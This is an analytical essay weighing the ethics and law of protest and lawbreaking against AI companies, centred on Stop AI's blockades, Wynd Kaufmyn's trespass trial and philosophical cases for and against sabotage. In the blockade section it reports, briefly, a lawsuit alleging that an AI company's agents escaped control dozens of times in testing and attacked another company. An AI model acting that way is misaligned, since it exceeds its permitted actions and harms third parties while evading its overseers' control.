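*Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason for restraint, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a hundred people who fear AI each consider whether a blockade of OpenAI would help. Ninety-five conclude that it would do harm, perhaps by making engineers hostile to safety work or making the subject look mad. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the blockade happens anyway, because five people are enough to hold one. Those five are also more likely to have overestimated the benefits than to have noticed something the other ninety-five missed. The commenter who raises the problem advises would-be blockaders to consult a larger group first and take its objections seriously.

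The same commenter thinks the mistake would do more damage in AI protest than in climate protest. There have been so many climate protests that one more is unlikely to change how people see the cause, while early protests against AI may influence later ones. But a group can take the advice too far. If protesters act only when nearly everyone agrees, they will not try anything new, and some successful protests looked foolish to sympathisers beforehand. Protesters can also turn the argument against the AI companies. A few firms are building systems that many people consider too dangerous to build, and the rest of the world may have to live with the consequences of the most optimistic firm's judgement.

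These practical reasons depend on predictions about how the public and politicians will react. If sit-ins won allies, PauseAI would have less reason to avoid them, but Singer's objection to coercing a majority would be just as strong.

### Lawbreaking to reopen a question

In *Democratic Disobedience*, Markovits (2005), a law professor at Yale, argues that lawbreaking can sometimes serve majority rule. In his view, a democracy has to do more than count votes. People who lose a vote can see the result as partly their own only if they and their opponents first had a real argument about it, through parties, elections and public debate. The same institutions make decisions hard to reopen, which is necessary because a country that constantly reconsidered everything would get nothing done. But they sometimes keep a question closed that citizens would answer differently if they got the chance.

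He compares this to a person who decides to eat out and stops thinking about the cost. When she walks into an absurdly luxurious dining room, she remembers the money and may change her mind. An illegal protest can make a country reconsider in a similar way.

Markovits argues that losing an argument doesn't entitle anyone to break the law. There must be what he calls a democratic deficit, in which the political process has failed to engage with the question. Typically, an option has significant public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference. Protesters may then break the law to make the public take up the question, but not to force a particular answer. Markovits doesn't rule out coercion for this purpose. The justification ends once the public has taken up the question, even if it decides to keep the policy the protesters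 oppose.

This is also a reply to Dworkin's objection to coercing a majority over policy. On Markovits's account, protesters can accept that the majority is entitled to decide and complain only that it hasn't yet done so. In the co-operative, a member could padlock the boiler room if the committee kept leaving the new boiler off the agenda. Once the meeting took place, he would have to hand over the key, however the vote went.

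Markovits gives the example of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), whose leaders rejected civil disobedience in the early 1960s because they thought it undemocratic for a minority to force its view on the government. Markovits thinks this was a mistake, because the public had never properly debated nuclear weapons. In the 1980s CND endorsed civil disobedience against new American missiles. The missiles arrived anyway, and the Labour Party lost the 1983 election badly after adopting CND's policy. But the government now had to defend its nuclear policy in public, which Markovits counts as a success.

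Many protesters would be disappointed with such a success. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and people who think they are about to die won't be content with a well-informed debate if they lose it. Markovits warns that a movement can undermine its justification by insisting on a particular outcome. Pull The Plug's demand that ordinary people get a real say in how society uses AI fits his theory better. But he also thinks the case for disobedience is weaker in Britain, where Pull The Plug is based, than in the United States, where changing the law is harder.

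Muller points out that citizens may also struggle to tell a democratic deficit, in which they have lost any share in the majority's decisions, from a mere difference of opinion with the majority. People who lose a debate, whatever their cause, are tempted to conclude that it wasn't a real one. Markovits suggests that protesters avoid proposing a policy of their own, but Muller doubts this because a clear alternative attracts more attention than a complaint about procedure.

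### Blocked debates and imperfect democracies

The political theorist William Smith defends civil disobedience as a way to repair public debate. He devotes a chapter of *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013) to "deliberative inertia", in which a debate is so stuck that some arguments can't get a hearing. By Muller's account, he thinks protesters need an urgent issue, and one sign of urgency is that the harm might be irreversible. There must also be a serious obstacle to debate, as when rich countries fail to control pollution that harms people abroad who have no influence over the decision.

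AI protesters can make a good case that their issue is urgent by this standard, since extinction is irreversible. They could also argue that money has distorted the debate. *Civil disobedience, the climate crisis and democracy* (2023) makes this argument about the fossil fuel industry and concludes that lawbreaking may help to restore honest decision-making. AI protesters could make a similar argument about Leading the Future, although a well-funded campaign doesn't prove that the other side can't get a hearing.

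Smith (2020), in *Deliberation in an Age of (Un)Civil Resistance*, is stricter than Markovits about coercion. He accepts pressure that wins publicity for an argument but not pressure that replaces one. He explains that open, non-violent protesters can prompt the public to reflect while leaving room for a conversation with their opponents. He distinguishes the disruption that a sit-down protest causes an organisation from the harassment of its employees. He also wants activists to direct disruption at the people responsible, because bystanders who suffer will resent it and opponents will use their resentment. The ten people at the main door do fairly well by these standards, since they inconvenience the company while its staff use a side entrance. If they sat in the road, they would mostly delay bus passengers.

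In *Civil Disobedience — Between Symbolic Politics and Real Confrontation* (2012), the political philosopher Robin Celikates goes further than Smith, arguing that all real democracies have lasting faults. Representatives don't fully represent people, and some citizens have far more power in public debate than others. Citizens sometimes have to act outside existing institutions, because those institutions are unlikely to repair these faults. They do so less to win a particular policy than to start or restart political involvement.

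Celikates thinks protesters also need some confrontation, such as a blockade or an occupation, because without it they are only appealing to the conscience of the powerful. But he thinks militants are wrong to expect to defeat the state in the street. He might therefore find the ten people too polite, because if everyone at the company can avoid them by using another door, they are unlikely to make anyone face the issue.

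Celikates's argument covers AI protesters, but it also covers nearly everyone else. The cancer patients protesting at the regulator also live in an imperfect democracy and could also say that powerful people have ignored them. Celikates needn't approve of every such protest, because he separates what counts as civil disobedience from when it is justified. But we can't decide which protests are justified by pointing to imperfections that every democracy always has. For that, we need to know whether the process has failed on the particular question, as Markovits and Smith require.

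Some protesters may say they are acting for foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition of citizens breaking their own country's laws on behalf of outsiders. In the 1980s, for instance, Americans in the Sanctuary movement illegally helped asylum-seekers from Central America.

Those asylum-seekers, however, could ask for help. AI protesters mostly haven't asked the people they speak for. A woman in Lagos might fear superintelligence, or she might want the medicines AI could produce and resent protesters in San Francisco for delaying them. Nobody can ask future generations, who might want the technology too. These people's lack of a vote doesn't show which side they would take.

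### Has the process failed?

Some evidence suggests that ordinary politics is working. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and Transformer reports that it included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had pushed for from inside regulatory bodies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, including by fining companies. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, a comparable New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed AI legislation. Britain set up an AI Security Institute that recruited experts from leading laboratories to evaluate models. Advocates won much of this by lobbying and by working in government.

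American voters went to the polls in November 2026, about two weeks before Stop AI's members sat down at Anthropic's entrance. The company faces tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, according to Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO*. So the protesters broke the law just as a new legislature was preparing to take up their subject. They could answer that an election is a poor measure of what voters think about a single issue. A voter who wanted a pause on AI also had to think about taxes, immigration and health care, and perhaps neither candidate in her district offered a pause.

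The evidence that politics is captured or too slow is also substantial. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency requirements. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but they can abandon it without breaking any law. The United States and China agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI, which doesn't limit what anyone may build. No law in force stops a company from trying to create superintelligence.

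Governments have done less than the protesters want, but that doesn't mean the democratic process has failed. Legislators may have heard the warnings and judged that transparency rules are enough for now. To show that industry has captured the process, protesters would need evidence that the public wants stronger measures and that lobbying has blocked them.

Polls provide some of this evidence, but what they show depends on the question. In a recent survey of the British public, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found that 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Both someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants a worldwide ban could give that answer. De Simone says that a pause on artificial general intelligence is "broadly popular with the US public". To test this, a poll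 would have to mention the costs of a pause as well as the danger, because people often support a policy until they hear what they would lose.

Markovits thinks democracies are right to make changes difficult, so even a clear majority for a pause wouldn't be enough to show a democratic deficit. A gap between opinion and law counts as a deficit only if the process never properly engaged with the question. By this test, the case for a deficit is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1960, because warnings of extinction already get a hearing, though a ban on superintelligence may not yet have reached a vote in any major legislature.

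Whether politics is too slow depends on how soon the danger will arrive. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which quickly changed many people's minds. Yet Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and about another thirty to abolish slavery. A similar campaign begun now could finish in time if superintelligence is thirty years away, but if it is three years away, Congress might not act before it arrives. People who disagree about the date can therefore disagree about whether lawful protest has failed, even if they are judging the same laws.

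### What a clear decision would settle

Suppose Congress holds public hearings in 2027, with witnesses from both the companies and their critics, and then votes on a moratorium. That vote would be much better evidence of what the public's representatives want than a bill that dies quietly in committee or a clause slipped into a budget.

If Congress passed the moratorium, the symmetry test would apply to its opponents. Some engineers might secretly keep working on forbidden systems because they thought a pause would lead to deaths. They would be in the same position as the man with the padlock, and the protesters would expect them to stop.

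Under Markovits's theory, if Congress rejected the moratorium, the protesters could go on marching and lobbying, but they could no longer break the law on the ground that the country hadn't considered the question. This limit might not last, since he thinks changed circumstances can leave a policy without real democratic backing. If AI systems began to design their successors without human help, a vote from years earlier might no longer count as a decision about the new danger.

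Not everyone would have to stop disobeying after the vote. Lefkowitz thinks people may keep contesting a decision through restrained and persuasive disobedience. Someone acting for foreigners could argue that Congress had no authority to accept the risk on their behalf. Singer also leaves room to resist a decision that is appalling enough.

A protester can find out which argument she is relying on by asking what she would do if she lost a vote on the issue. If she would stop, or protest only lawfully, her complaint was about the lack of a democratic decision. If she would block the company's entrance again, her reason is the danger itself, and she needs an argument for overriding a majority that has listened to her and disagreed.

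## The case for physically blocking AI work, and the trial that tested it

Some protesters would keep blocking an AI company's doors even after losing a vote, because they believe the company will get people killed. Stop AI built its campaign on that belief. In October 2024 it announced that members would sit at the entrance gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office and return after each arrest until a judge held them in jail until trial, where they would plead necessity. One organiser said that if they won, they might be legally free to keep blocking the doors.

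### Defence of others

Stop AI argues that AI companies are about to do terrible harm and that the government won't stop them, so citizens may step in themselves, much as a passer-by may pull an attacker off a stranger. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, an activist claims a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat.

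Suppose a drunk coach driver is about to set off with forty passengers, and the depot manager won't get involved. A bystander who stands in front of the coach is trying to keep it from leaving, not to persuade anyone. She is right to stand there even if the passengers, who haven't noticed anything wrong, tell her to move. Stop AI sees its members as being in her position.

The bystander's case depends on the coach being about to leave, and Stop AI's case is weak on timing. In its announcement, the group put the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause extinction above 99 per cent. The organiser argued that machinery able to maintain and modify itself will produce failures that nobody can fully control, and that over a long enough period these will prove fatal. But the blockade is less urgent if that period is long, and the organiser also said that the announcement's line about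 such a system possibly arriving within the year made no sense. Someone who expects an eventual disaster has a good reason to campaign for a ban, but it is harder to see why she must block a gate on a particular day.

The organiser tried to meet this difficulty by planning for defendants to testify about extinction and also about the disinformation and deepfakes that OpenAI was allegedly already producing. Those harms are immediate enough, but they are much smaller than extinction, and few people would agree that a tool for making fake videos entitles strangers to close the offices of the company that sells it.

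To show that the government was ignoring the public, Stop AI cited a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. The organiser conceded that most Americans probably didn't feel strongly about it yet, since answering a poll takes little effort. Parts of government have begun to act. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state claims that the company lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The lawsuit makes Stop AI's fears look more reasonable, but it weakens the group's claim that the government ignores the public. However, the lawsuit came 21 months after the blockade that led to the trial, and it concerns a single attack,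 which makes it a much weaker measure than a ban.

### Stopping work and sounding an alarm

Stop AI claimed in its announcement that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser thought a small group could make trouble for OpenAI and attract attention, but that many other communities would then have to join in. Stop AI has therefore wanted its blockades both to stop work and to warn people, and an argument that justifies a blockade for one purpose may not justify it for the other.

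The case for physically blocking AI work depends on the protesters being right about the danger, whether or not anyone agrees with them, and on the blockade reducing that danger by enough to outweigh the harm it does. It can support long and unpopular blockades, but it fails if the work continues anyway. Its defenders also have to answer Dworkin's objection that protesters shouldn't force a majority to give up a policy merely because the protesters think it unwise.

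Protesters who want to warn people about AI need an audience and a clear message. They don't need to delay any engineers, and they are justified in causing only as much disruption as it takes to be heard. Their protest can be defensible even if they are wrong about the danger, because listeners can check the claim and reject it.

A protester might defend the disruption by saying that billions of lives are at stake, then call the protest symbolic when someone points out that it stopped nothing. But if the protest was symbolic, the number of lives at stake can't justify much disruption, because the protest did little to save them except by persuading people.

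### The chained door

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so police cited them and cut the chain.

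One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. NDTV reports that she had already spent short periods in jail for activism over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot.

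Kaufmyn was due to stand trial with Reichstadter and Kirchner, but the court postponed the trial, according to Particle's *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. By then police had jailed Reichstadter for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI, and Kirchner had missed a hearing. Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court cancelled the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

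Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and argued that she had acted out of necessity. The defence had on its side Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about uncontrolled AI for years. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected the necessity argument in June 2026 and convicted her on all four counts.

Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech and assembly. Later press reports still list that count. The other three convictions stood, including one for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, so the dismissal doesn't suggest that the Constitution protects chaining doors.

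The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, out of a possible maximum of a year. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she would serve seven days, starting on 14 August 2026, because each day in jail counts as two. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which bars her from the strip of pavement where police had said she could protest. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

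District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Russell said Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and thought it more unreasonable to let private companies create such risks for profit. A human rights group condemned the imprisonment as punishment for non-violent protest (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the non-profit Evitable, said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

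Each of these readings leaves something out. Jenkins's office gives no example of anyone the protesters put in danger, and its account of the evidence doesn't mention anyone being injured or trapped inside. Kaufmyn's supporters describe the protest as speech, but police had offered her a place to speak a few feet away. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, anyone watching could see what was wrong with the rule she broke, whereas Kaufmyn presumably doesn't object to trespass law.

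### California's six requirements

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a model instruction for judges to read to juries, requires a defendant who pleads necessity to prove six things. The defendant only has to show that each is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors need to establish a crime.

Kaufmyn must have acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else. According to the notes to the instruction, the harm must be in the immediate future. Nobody claimed that OpenAI would release a lethal system that weekend in February 2025. Kaufmyn could reply that an emergency depends on when people must act to prevent a harm. Someone who has swallowed a slow poison faces an emergency today if the antidote works only today. She would then need evidence that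 the chance to stop superintelligence was running out around then, and experts disagree on that forecast.

She doesn't seem to need proof that extinction is more likely than not. If a man smells gas and breaks into a neighbour's kitchen to turn off the stove, he can plead necessity even if the house would probably have been fine. He must show that there was an emergency and that his reaction was reasonable.

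She must also have had no adequate legal alternative, and this was probably her biggest problem. The police had offered to let her protest on the pavement. She could also have lobbied. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI calls for governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, and says most people he meets in Congress haven't heard about the danger and are often very concerned when they do. If that is true in 2026, lobbying can't have been exhausted in early 2025. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

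The act must not have created a greater danger than the one it avoided. A chained door clearly meets this requirement if the danger it avoided was human extinction. But a juror who thought the chain did nothing to reduce the risk from AI could have weighed the small hazard of a locked exit against no benefit.

Kaufmyn's strongest point is her sincerity, because the necessity defense requires that she actually believed the act was necessary. She risked a year in jail for a cause that brought her no personal gain. However, a person can sincerely believe that AI is deadly without believing that a padlock will prevent the deaths. Before the trial she told Gazetteer SF, "I'm just focused on getting the message out", which a prosecutor could use as evidence that she saw the blockade as publicity.

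A reasonable person in her position would also have to have believed that her action was necessary. Russell's expertise helped here because it made the fear look credible, but Stop AI's own figures made it look less so. Its announcement drew on a survey of AI researchers whose average estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, within a century was about 14 per cent, which is frightening but far below 99. An expert on AI can also explain why the technology is dangerous but may not be able to explain why someone should chain a door on a Saturday.

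The last requirement is that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A retired teacher can easily meet it, but it would be harder for some of the former AI researchers who now campaign against the companies.

Jurors don't have to give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show which requirement Kaufmyn failed to meet. They may have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still convicted her because she could have stepped onto the pavement.

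### Direct and indirect disobedience

Federal courts on the American west coast would probably not have let a jury consider her defence. In December 1989 thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador's civil war. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and obstructed the office's work. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider a necessity defence. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) and ruled out the defence for all "indirect" civil disobedience.

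The court called disobedience indirect when protesters break a law, or interfere with a policy, that isn't what they are protesting. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters disobeyed directly, because they were challenging the rule that kept them from sitting there. The court also imagined a city ordering that a suspected carcinogen be added to its drinking water. People who physically blocked the delivery would be acting directly, because they would prevent a specific harm.

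The court gave three reasons why indirect protesters can never prove necessity. A policy that Congress has validly adopted doesn't count as a harm in law. Breaking the law doesn't prevent the killings, because Congress would still have to change its mind. And because Congress can always change its mind, protesters always have a legal alternative, however slim its chances of success.

The objection that protesters depend on Congress changing its mind seems to prove too much. A person who breaks the glass on a fire alarm also depends on firefighters choosing to come, yet the alarm is still useful. The difference is that firefighters nearly always come, whereas Congress mostly ignores people who splash fake blood in tax offices. The causal objection is therefore better understood as one about probability. A protest that was very likely to bring help quickly could overcome it, but Stop AI's protests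 have not been likely to do that.

*Schoon* did not bind the California court that tried Kaufmyn, and its reasoning only partly fits AI. Kaufmyn went to the door of the company whose work she feared, rather than protesting against a government program, so she is closer to the people blocking the carcinogen in *Schoon*'s example than to the protesters in the tax office. But the people in that example stop a particular delivery. No dangerous shipment was due through OpenAI's front door that afternoon, and much of the work of developing AI happens on computers in distant data centres.

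Climate activists have had more success with this argument. In October 2016 Ken Ward broke into a pipeline facility in Washington State and shut a valve, which temporarily stopped Canadian tar sands oil from reaching refineries. Before his trial, the judge excluded all evidence of necessity. The first jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the second convicted him of burglary. In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed that conviction and ordered a new trial, because Ward had a right to present his necessity defence to a jury.

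The judges in Ward's case considered whether his act was purely symbolic. They reasoned that it would have been if he had been protesting only against global warming as a whole, because his effect on it would have been so tiny. But Ward also objected to tar sands oil in particular, as an unusually potent cause of warming, and he physically stopped some of it. The judges looked at what he was trying to do, so he didn't have to prove that he had prevented any damage. He had also worked on environmental issues for more than 40 years and offered evidence that most of his lawful efforts had failed. The judges said a jury should decide whether that history made further lawful efforts futile.

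Another division of the Washington Court of Appeals decided the opposite a year later, in *State v. Spokane County Dist. Court* (2020). George Taylor, a clergyman, had stood on railway tracks and refused to leave, to prevent harm from climate change and train derailments. The court held that he had reasonable legal alternatives even if these "had not brought about timely legislative changes". Because the two decisions conflicted on this point, the Washington Supreme Court took up Taylor's case in *State of Washington v. Spokane County District Court and Reverend George Taylor* (2021).

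Even the judges who sided with Ward might not have sided with Stop AI. Ward could show that he had stopped oil from flowing, whereas the protesters at OpenAI's door could show only that they had delayed anyone who wanted to use it on a Saturday. If their target was the whole race to superintelligence, their effect was as tiny as one valve's effect on the climate. They also had a much shorter record of trying lawful means. Ward had been trying them since the 1970s, while Stop AI held its first blockade in the same year that Reichstadter arrived in San Francisco.

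### What a guilty verdict leaves open

The jury decided only that Kaufmyn hadn't proved a legal defence, not that she acted wrongly. Courts restrict the necessity defence partly for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular protester is right. The *Schoon* judges worried that allowing it would force courts to choose which political causes deserve an excuse. They also thought that defendants mostly wanted to use the courtroom to publicise their grievances.

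California's rules illustrate the worry. Its courts don't allow the defence to people who interfere with someone else's constitutional right, and the standard example is a protester at an abortion clinic. That protester may be as sincere as Kaufmyn and also thinks he is saving lives. A judge needs a rule that works for both of them. Kaufmyn only had to be right about AI when she decided what to do, although she had to remember that the clinic protester feels just as certain.

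The legal test also demands too much in one respect. Under *Schoon*, the mere possibility that Congress will act counts as a reasonable alternative to breaking the law. Morally, that can't be enough. If a dam will burst tomorrow and the water board meets next month, the villagers downstream don't have to wait for the meeting. A moral test would depend on how likely lawful means are to work, and how soon.

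Judges also look for a close link between the crime and preventing the harm, preferably one in which the act alone prevents it. But a small part in a joint effort can have moral value. Someone passing buckets in a line of people fighting a fire is doing something worthwhile even though no single bucket matters. Stop AI's members could say that they are starting such a line, but they would then need some reason to think that others will join it.

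One of the *Schoon* judges, Ferdinand Fernandez, doubted that necessity should rest only on weighing benefits against harms, and suggested that it might depend on what is "right and proper conduct under the circumstances". For a blockade, that standard might excuse a decent person who does what she can against a terrible danger and achieves nothing, but it might also condemn someone who locks strangers out of their workplace, even if the benefits outweigh the harms, because they never agreed to make sacrifices for her cause.

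Lambek (1987), however, argued in *Necessity and International Law* that judges violate peace activists' constitutional rights when they exclude the activists' evidence. Kaufmyn's trial came closer to what he wanted, since the jurors heard an eminent scientist testify for her. Stop AI had hoped that ordinary people who heard the evidence would take its side, but the only jury to hear it was not persuaded. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

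### What a blockade stops, and who pays for it

Suppose a blockade keeps every employee out of an AI company's office for half an hour on a working day. The company loses at most half an hour of work, and probably less, because staff can work on laptops in a café and its models keep training on computers elsewhere. If the danger comes from a race between companies, delaying only one of them this briefly barely changes when the race ends.

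A defender could answer that even tiny delays are valuable when everyone's life is at stake. If eight billion people are going to die, postponing their deaths by half an hour gives them more than 450,000 years of life between them, which would outweigh a lot of inconvenience to engineers. But this holds only if blocking a door for half an hour postpones superintelligence by half an hour, and there is no reason to expect that. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could also use the same arithmetic to show that each half-hour of delay kills thousands of patients.

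The better argument is that small blockades may grow into large ones. If ten thousand people surrounded the laboratories every day, companies would struggle to work and governments would have to respond. Reichstadter had this in mind in November 2026 when he called the sit-in at Anthropic a first step towards mass action. So far there is little sign of that growth. Before the February 2025 blockade, Stop AI said that at least six people would risk arrest, and police arrested three, according to KTVU. Police arrested four at the Anthropic sit-in 21 months later. About 20 people came to each of the group's press conferences on Kaufmyn's trial and sentence, while more than 100 joined the lawful rally outside Anthropic just before the sit-in.

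A blockade also affects people who aren't building AI. A researcher who can't get in may work from home, but a cleaner, receptionist or caterer on an hourly wage may lose pay, and the security guard has to deal with the confrontation. These people have little say over what the company does. Their losses from a single hour are small, but they would add up if Stop AI got the daily blockades it originally wanted. The group would then owe these workers a better justification than the claim that the chief executive is reckless.

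Chaining a door is also worse than sitting in front of it. In a fire or medical emergency, protesters sitting there can stand up and move, but a chain stays in place until someone finds the key or cuts the padlock. The risk was probably low, since it was a Saturday, the protesters and then the police were right there, and the building may have had other exits. Still, the protesters were imposing a danger on people inside without their consent, which is what they accuse OpenAI of doing to the world. The danger they attribute to OpenAI is far greater, but a group whose complaint is about consent has a special reason to leave the exits clear.

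Blocking a public road is much more dangerous to bystanders. In April 2024 seven pro-Palestinian protesters stopped southbound traffic on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge for four hours, and any ambulance behind them would have been stuck. David (2026) reports in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail* that a jury convicted them of several misdemeanours in July 2026 but couldn't agree on trespass or on felony conspiracy, the most serious charge. They faced up to about five years in prison. Stop AI's protesters chose a more sensible target, since they inconvenienced only the company they blame and the people who work there.

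Since the chain stopped almost no work, the blockade is easier to defend as communication, and it should meet the standards for communication. A banner on the pavement would have carried the same words, but trespassing got the protesters arrested, which showed that they were serious and gave reporters a story. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the press conference at the start of Kaufmyn's trial. But when she went to jail, the Guardian and Indian and Israeli outlets covered it, and Democracy Now! broadcast her voice from the county jail. Her punishment seems to have attracted more attention than the padlock did, as King would have expected.

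Kaufmyn used the broadcast to say that AI may kill everyone, that it was fuelling genocide in Gaza, mass surveillance, fascism, suicides and mass shootings, and that technology executives expect to upload themselves and become immortal. Some listeners will have found one of these claims convincing, but others will have stopped listening when they heard one they thought absurd. Going to jail is a large sacrifice for a few minutes of attention, and she might have used those minutes better by making one claim she could defend.

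The sit-in at Anthropic on 19 November 2026 was better designed as an appeal. It took place at noon on a Thursday, when the company was in the news because its shares had just begun trading. KTVU describes people sitting in front of the doors and doesn't mention a chain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Krueger doubted the day's demonstrations would influence Anthropic's employees, some of whom he thought had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". But the protesters told KTVU that they hoped to raise public awareness and win support from both parties in the new Congress. Those aims make the sit-in an appeal to voters and legislators, and people who expect Congress to help can't easily claim that blocking a door was the only way left to prevent the disaster.

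## The case for covert lawbreaking and property damage, and the case against it

The Stop AI members who sat down at Anthropic's entrance let the police arrest them and told reporters why they were there. Some writers think that people may also break the law in secret, or destroy property, when open protest can't work. These writers mostly had racism, migration or the climate in mind, and parts of their argument are hard to apply to AI.

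### Delmas and the duty to resist

Most people think they ought to obey the law, at least in a reasonably just country. A review of Candice Delmas's 2018 book *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the four explanations she considers for this duty. It may come from a duty to support just institutions, or to do our fair share in arrangements that benefit us. It may also come from a duty to help people in grave danger, which we can do better together under a government, or from the respect that members of a political community owe one another and show by obeying its laws. Delmas argues that whichever explanation we accept, it will sometimes require us to disobey.

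Suppose a government is about to deport a family to a country where soldiers will probably kill them, and a neighbour hides them in her attic. If we should obey the law because doing so protects people from danger, the neighbour has the same reason to break it. She also has to act in secret and lie to the police, or the family will be deported. Delmas therefore thinks that disobedience can be uncivil and still justified, and is sometimes a duty. Northeastern University's summary of her book, *A Duty to Resist*, lists leaks, sabotage and armed self-defence among the acts she thinks can be necessary.

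She doesn't think sincere principles are enough to justify breaking the law. In *All About Incivility* (2019), an interview with her university's political review, NUPR, she points out that the Ku Klux Klan broke the law on principle too. She thinks lawbreakers also need a worthwhile cause and means reasonably related to it. Anyone who uses violence must also show that it is necessary and proportionate, and protesters should always protect people's "fundamental interests in life and bodily integrity". She defends Black Americans who took up arms against racist attackers in the segregated South, because the police refused to protect them, but she rejects punching Nazis.

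Of Delmas's arguments, the duty to help people in danger is the easiest for AI protesters to use. But that duty is clearest when the danger is evident, as it is for the family in the attic, and the danger from AI is in dispute. Delmas also thinks an offensive protest can expose a society that claims to treat everyone as an equal while excluding some of its members. That argument hardly fits AI. Extinction would kill AI executives along with everybody else, so the protesters' main complaint isn't that society values their lives less than other people's.

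### Why stop at civil disobedience?

In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* (2019), Ten-Herng Lai argues that we should either reject civil disobedience in reasonably just countries or accept that uncivil disobedience, such as secret lawbreaking or property damage, is sometimes justified there too. People usually defend civil disobedience by saying that the law deserves obedience because it serves some value, such as justice or fair decision-making, and that a protester who breaks it openly sometimes serves that value better. Lai replies that a protester who breaks it secretly or destroys property may serve the value better still.

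One of his examples comes from Taiwan, where statues honoured Chiang Kai-shek, a dictator whose regime tortured and killed thousands of people. Survivors and their supporters tried to get the statues removed legally, and when that failed, some vandalised them. In late 2017 the government began legislating to remove the statues.

Lai also challenges the assumption that uncivil protest does more harm than civil protest. Throwing paint at a statue means someone must pay to clean it, but occupying an airport runway may strand thousands of travellers who have done nothing wrong. He borrows a principle from the ethics of self-defence, that those responsible for a wrong should bear more of the burden of stopping it. By that principle, sabotage against a company poisoning a river may be fairer than a roadblock that delays nurses.

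He requires uncivil protest to be necessary and proportionate, and thinks indiscriminate harm will usually fail the test. His limit on harm to people is looser than Delmas's. He defends protesters who fight back against police brutality, and thinks violence or the threat of it can sometimes deter racist violence. He regards violence against people as harder to justify than damage to property, but doesn't rule it out.

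AI protesters would have trouble meeting a condition in his argument about the environment. He calls sabotage the most appropriate response to a deadly hazard "if it will genuinely save people's lives". A saboteur might know that disabling a leaking chemical tank would save lives, but to know the same about AI, she would have to know both that the system is deadly and that damaging one company's equipment would keep everyone from building it.

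### Malm and the pipeline

*How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, by the Swedish climate activist and academic Andreas Malm, is mostly an argument about strategy. According to *Sabotage Can Be Done Softly* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Malm argues that activists have occasionally closed a mine or blocked a permit, while companies have kept investing more in fossil fuels and extracting more of them. He concludes that the climate movement needs "another stage beyond absolute non-violence".

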